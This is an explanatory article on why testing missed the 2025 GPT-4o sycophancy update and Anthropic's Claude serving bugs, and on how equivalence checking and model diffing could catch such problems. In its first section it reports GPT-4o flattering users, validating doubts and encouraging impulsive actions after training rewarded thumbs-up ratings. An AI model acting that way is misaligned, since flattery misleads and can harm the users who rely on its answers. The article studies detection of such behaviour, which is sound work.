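In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. That August and September, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software that ran them. Both companies had tested their changes before release and later explained why the tests missed the problems.

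### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

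Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but this didn't show the combination was safe. Suppose a flattering answer has a net reward of −0.4, so training discourages it, and two changes each add 0.25. Either change alone leaves the reward negative, but both together raise it to +0.1, so training starts to encourage flattery.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
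| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not track flattery |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the new model | Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. Although the testers had vague concerns, the results were good everywhere else, and the company chose to release the update.

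The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-ups, which training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test, and a larger test would have had the same bias.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was also validating users' doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

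OpenAI then added flattery to its release tests and committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. The new test covers only flattery. Expert testers might notice problems that no test covers, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happens often, blocking a release whenever a tester feels uneasy would stop many good updates.

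### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces Claude's bad answers to three faults that overlapped in time.

Starting on August 5, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this more common on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later messages usually went to the same one, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

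The second was a configuration error on TPU servers, introduced on August 25. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third involved the choice of the next token. The software picks at random from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because steps that should have agreed on the highest probability used different precision. For example, one step might calculate a probability of 0.4009 in 32-bit arithmetic while another rounds it to 0.4004 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the software then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4009, it discards the most likely one. Anthropic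 added a workaround.

In August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been compensating for a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method should have been inaccurate only for unlikely tokens, but a compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chip was processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

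### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The decline would also have been hard to measure because only a small share of requests was affected. If a request sent to the wrong server was 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. By the earlier calculation, a suite of 1,000 questions can detect a drop of about 2.8 points, so it would probably have missed the fault for most of the month. It would have missed the fault entirely if its questions were not routed the same way as users' requests.

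User reports were hard to interpret because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

The company's public notices show that it separated the faults gradually. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes an August notice about a problem that affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed a software update on August 28. The dates match those of the TPU configuration error, which affected Sonnet 4 until September 2. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced two resolved faults on September 9 and three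 days later added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the configuration error and replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one. It added a release test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

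InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small component at a time. The code Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only prints its results, so a person has to check them. An automatic test could check that the most likely token is always kept, without judging the quality of Claude's answers. It would have to run under many conditions, because this bug appeared only under some of them.

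### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users reported another decline in early 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained.
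- On March 26, it introduced a feature to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude increasingly lost track of why it was doing a task. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 in its final response. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

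The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Several weeks of testing had found no regressions from the word limits. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time to measure each one's effect, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small suite could easily miss a drop of that size. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's instructions and plans to release more gradually any change that might reduce quality.

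### Comparing two implementations of one model

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, so testers could expect its answers to differ from the old ones and had to decide which differences were bad. In the 2025 Claude incident, the weights stayed the same, so the probabilities should have too. Any difference beyond rounding was a fault, and testers could look for one without judging whether the answers were good.

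A tester can run a trusted implementation and a faster one on the same input and compare their intermediate values at every stage. The first stage where the values differ by more than rounding error is probably close to the bug. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) describes a tool, TTrace, that does this for training runs spread over many chips. The method might also have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug if the tester had run it under conditions that trigger the bug, since Anthropic notes that its demonstration code gives the right result on an ordinary processor.

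Zhan and colleagues instead try to establish that two implementations compute the same function. Their tool, Emerge, represents each one as a computation graph, a diagram of every operation and the values it receives. They used it to compare Hugging Face's Transformers library, which provides reference implementations of many models, with vLLM, which runs the same models faster. The tool works in six steps:

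1. It matches the two graphs' inputs and weights, even if one graph stores a table of weights with rows and columns swapped.
2. Wherever both graphs apply the same operation to matching values, it marks the results as equal.
3. It runs both graphs and looks for other intermediate results that are nearly the same.
4. For each such pair, it proposes a general rule that would explain the match. For example, cutting an array into pieces 512 numbers wide is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces, but only if the array is 1,536 wide.
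5. It tries to prove the rule with an SMT solver. If the solver can't represent one of the operations, the tool tests the rule on random inputs.
6. It marks the pair as equal and continues until it has matched the final outputs or can make no more progress. If it fails, it reports the earliest difference that it could not explain.

The tool found 10 of 13 known bugs, while TTrace, which was not designed for comparing different software libraries, found seven. It also found eight new problems, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, vLLM left out an adjustment that an early Qwen model needs for long inputs, so the error appeared only when an input exceeded the model's basic context window. The tool took between 11 seconds and about six minutes to establish equivalence for each of five correct pairs of implementations, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

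That is far larger than any network VeryDiff can handle. The problem is easier here because both implementations use the same weights, so the tool can match whole operations without calculating bounds on what each neuron might do.

Two of the three missed bugs were in parts of the program that the test inputs never activated. The third was in weight loading, which happens outside the graph. Anthropic's routing fault was also outside the model's calculation, so comparing graphs would not have found it.

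### What a tolerance allows

Two correct implementations rarely give identical numbers, because the order of additions affects rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A tester therefore has to allow some difference, so a match doesn't prove that the two implementations behave identically.

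If the tolerance is too small, rounding causes false alarms, and if it is too large, real bugs pass. One of the known bugs was in Google's Gemma model, where one implementation used an approximation of the GELU function and the other used the exact version. The two versions never differ by more than about 0.0005, and Zhan and colleagues match values with a default tolerance of 0.01, so comparing values at that step alone would have missed the bug. Their tool did find it, probably because it also rejects rules whose operations have inconsistent settings.

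The tool's result also differs from ε-equivalence. After the tool marks two intermediate results as equal, it keeps one and recalculates the later steps from it. This stops an early rounding difference from causing false alarms later, but it also means the tool doesn't measure how far the final outputs can drift apart. If each of 40 layers added a difference of 0.005, the total could reach 0.2, or more if later layers amplified earlier differences.

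"Equivalent" here means that the two graphs would give the same results in exact arithmetic, if all the rules are correct. The tool applied its own rules 86 times across the five models. It had proved the rule in 64 of those cases and only tested it on random inputs in the other 22. Many of the unproved rules concern attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier tokens. All five models rely on attention, so probably none of the five results is a complete proof. Zhan and colleagues saw no unproved rule lead to a wrong result but acknowledge that one could.

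### Looking for differences nobody listed

Comparing exact values would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because almost every answer to an open question changes when a model's weights change. The tester needs to know what kind of change occurred, and can try to identify it without a list of traits to check by using either of two methods, both often called model diffing.

In one method, the tester runs both versions on the same prompts and gives pairs of answers to another language model, which suggests descriptions of how they differ, such as "the new version praises the user's plan before assessing it." A second model then checks each description against answers to fresh prompts, which aren't labeled by version. The fresh prompts matter because a language model can find an accidental pattern in almost any small set of texts.

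The choice of prompts also affects whether a test detects a change. Suppose the share of flattering answers to requests for personal advice rises from 8% to 20%. On 500 such prompts, the checker would find about 100 flattering answers from the new version and 40 from the old one. If only 10 of the 500 prompts asked for advice and the rest were about mathematics and code, it would find about two from the new version and one from the old. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

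The other method compares the models' internal activity and requires access to their weights. A network called a crosscoder learns a set of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable topic or style. It describes both versions with the same features:

old activity ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · uᵢ

new activity ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the patterns that represent the feature in the old and new versions. Training favors descriptions that use few features at a time. If vᵢ is large and uᵢ is close to zero, the feature may be new. The tester can then read the inputs that activate it most strongly to work out what it represents.

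This can produce false alarms. Training also favors small patterns, so it can shrink a weak uᵢ to zero even when the old version has the feature. The method can also miss a change, because an update might make an existing feature active more often without altering its pattern. The tester should also compare how often each feature is active in the two versions.

Researchers can measure either method's hit rate by training a known change into a model and checking whether the method finds it. They can measure false alarms from written descriptions by comparing two sets of answers from the same version. Both figures matter because most proposed differences may be wrong. Suppose a model suggests 40 descriptions, of which two are true, and the checker accepts 90% of true descriptions and 5% of false ones. On average, it will accept 1.8 true descriptions and 1.9 false ones, so about half of the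 differences it accepts will be false. The hit rate may be lower in practice, because deliberately trained changes are often stronger and narrower than accidental ones.
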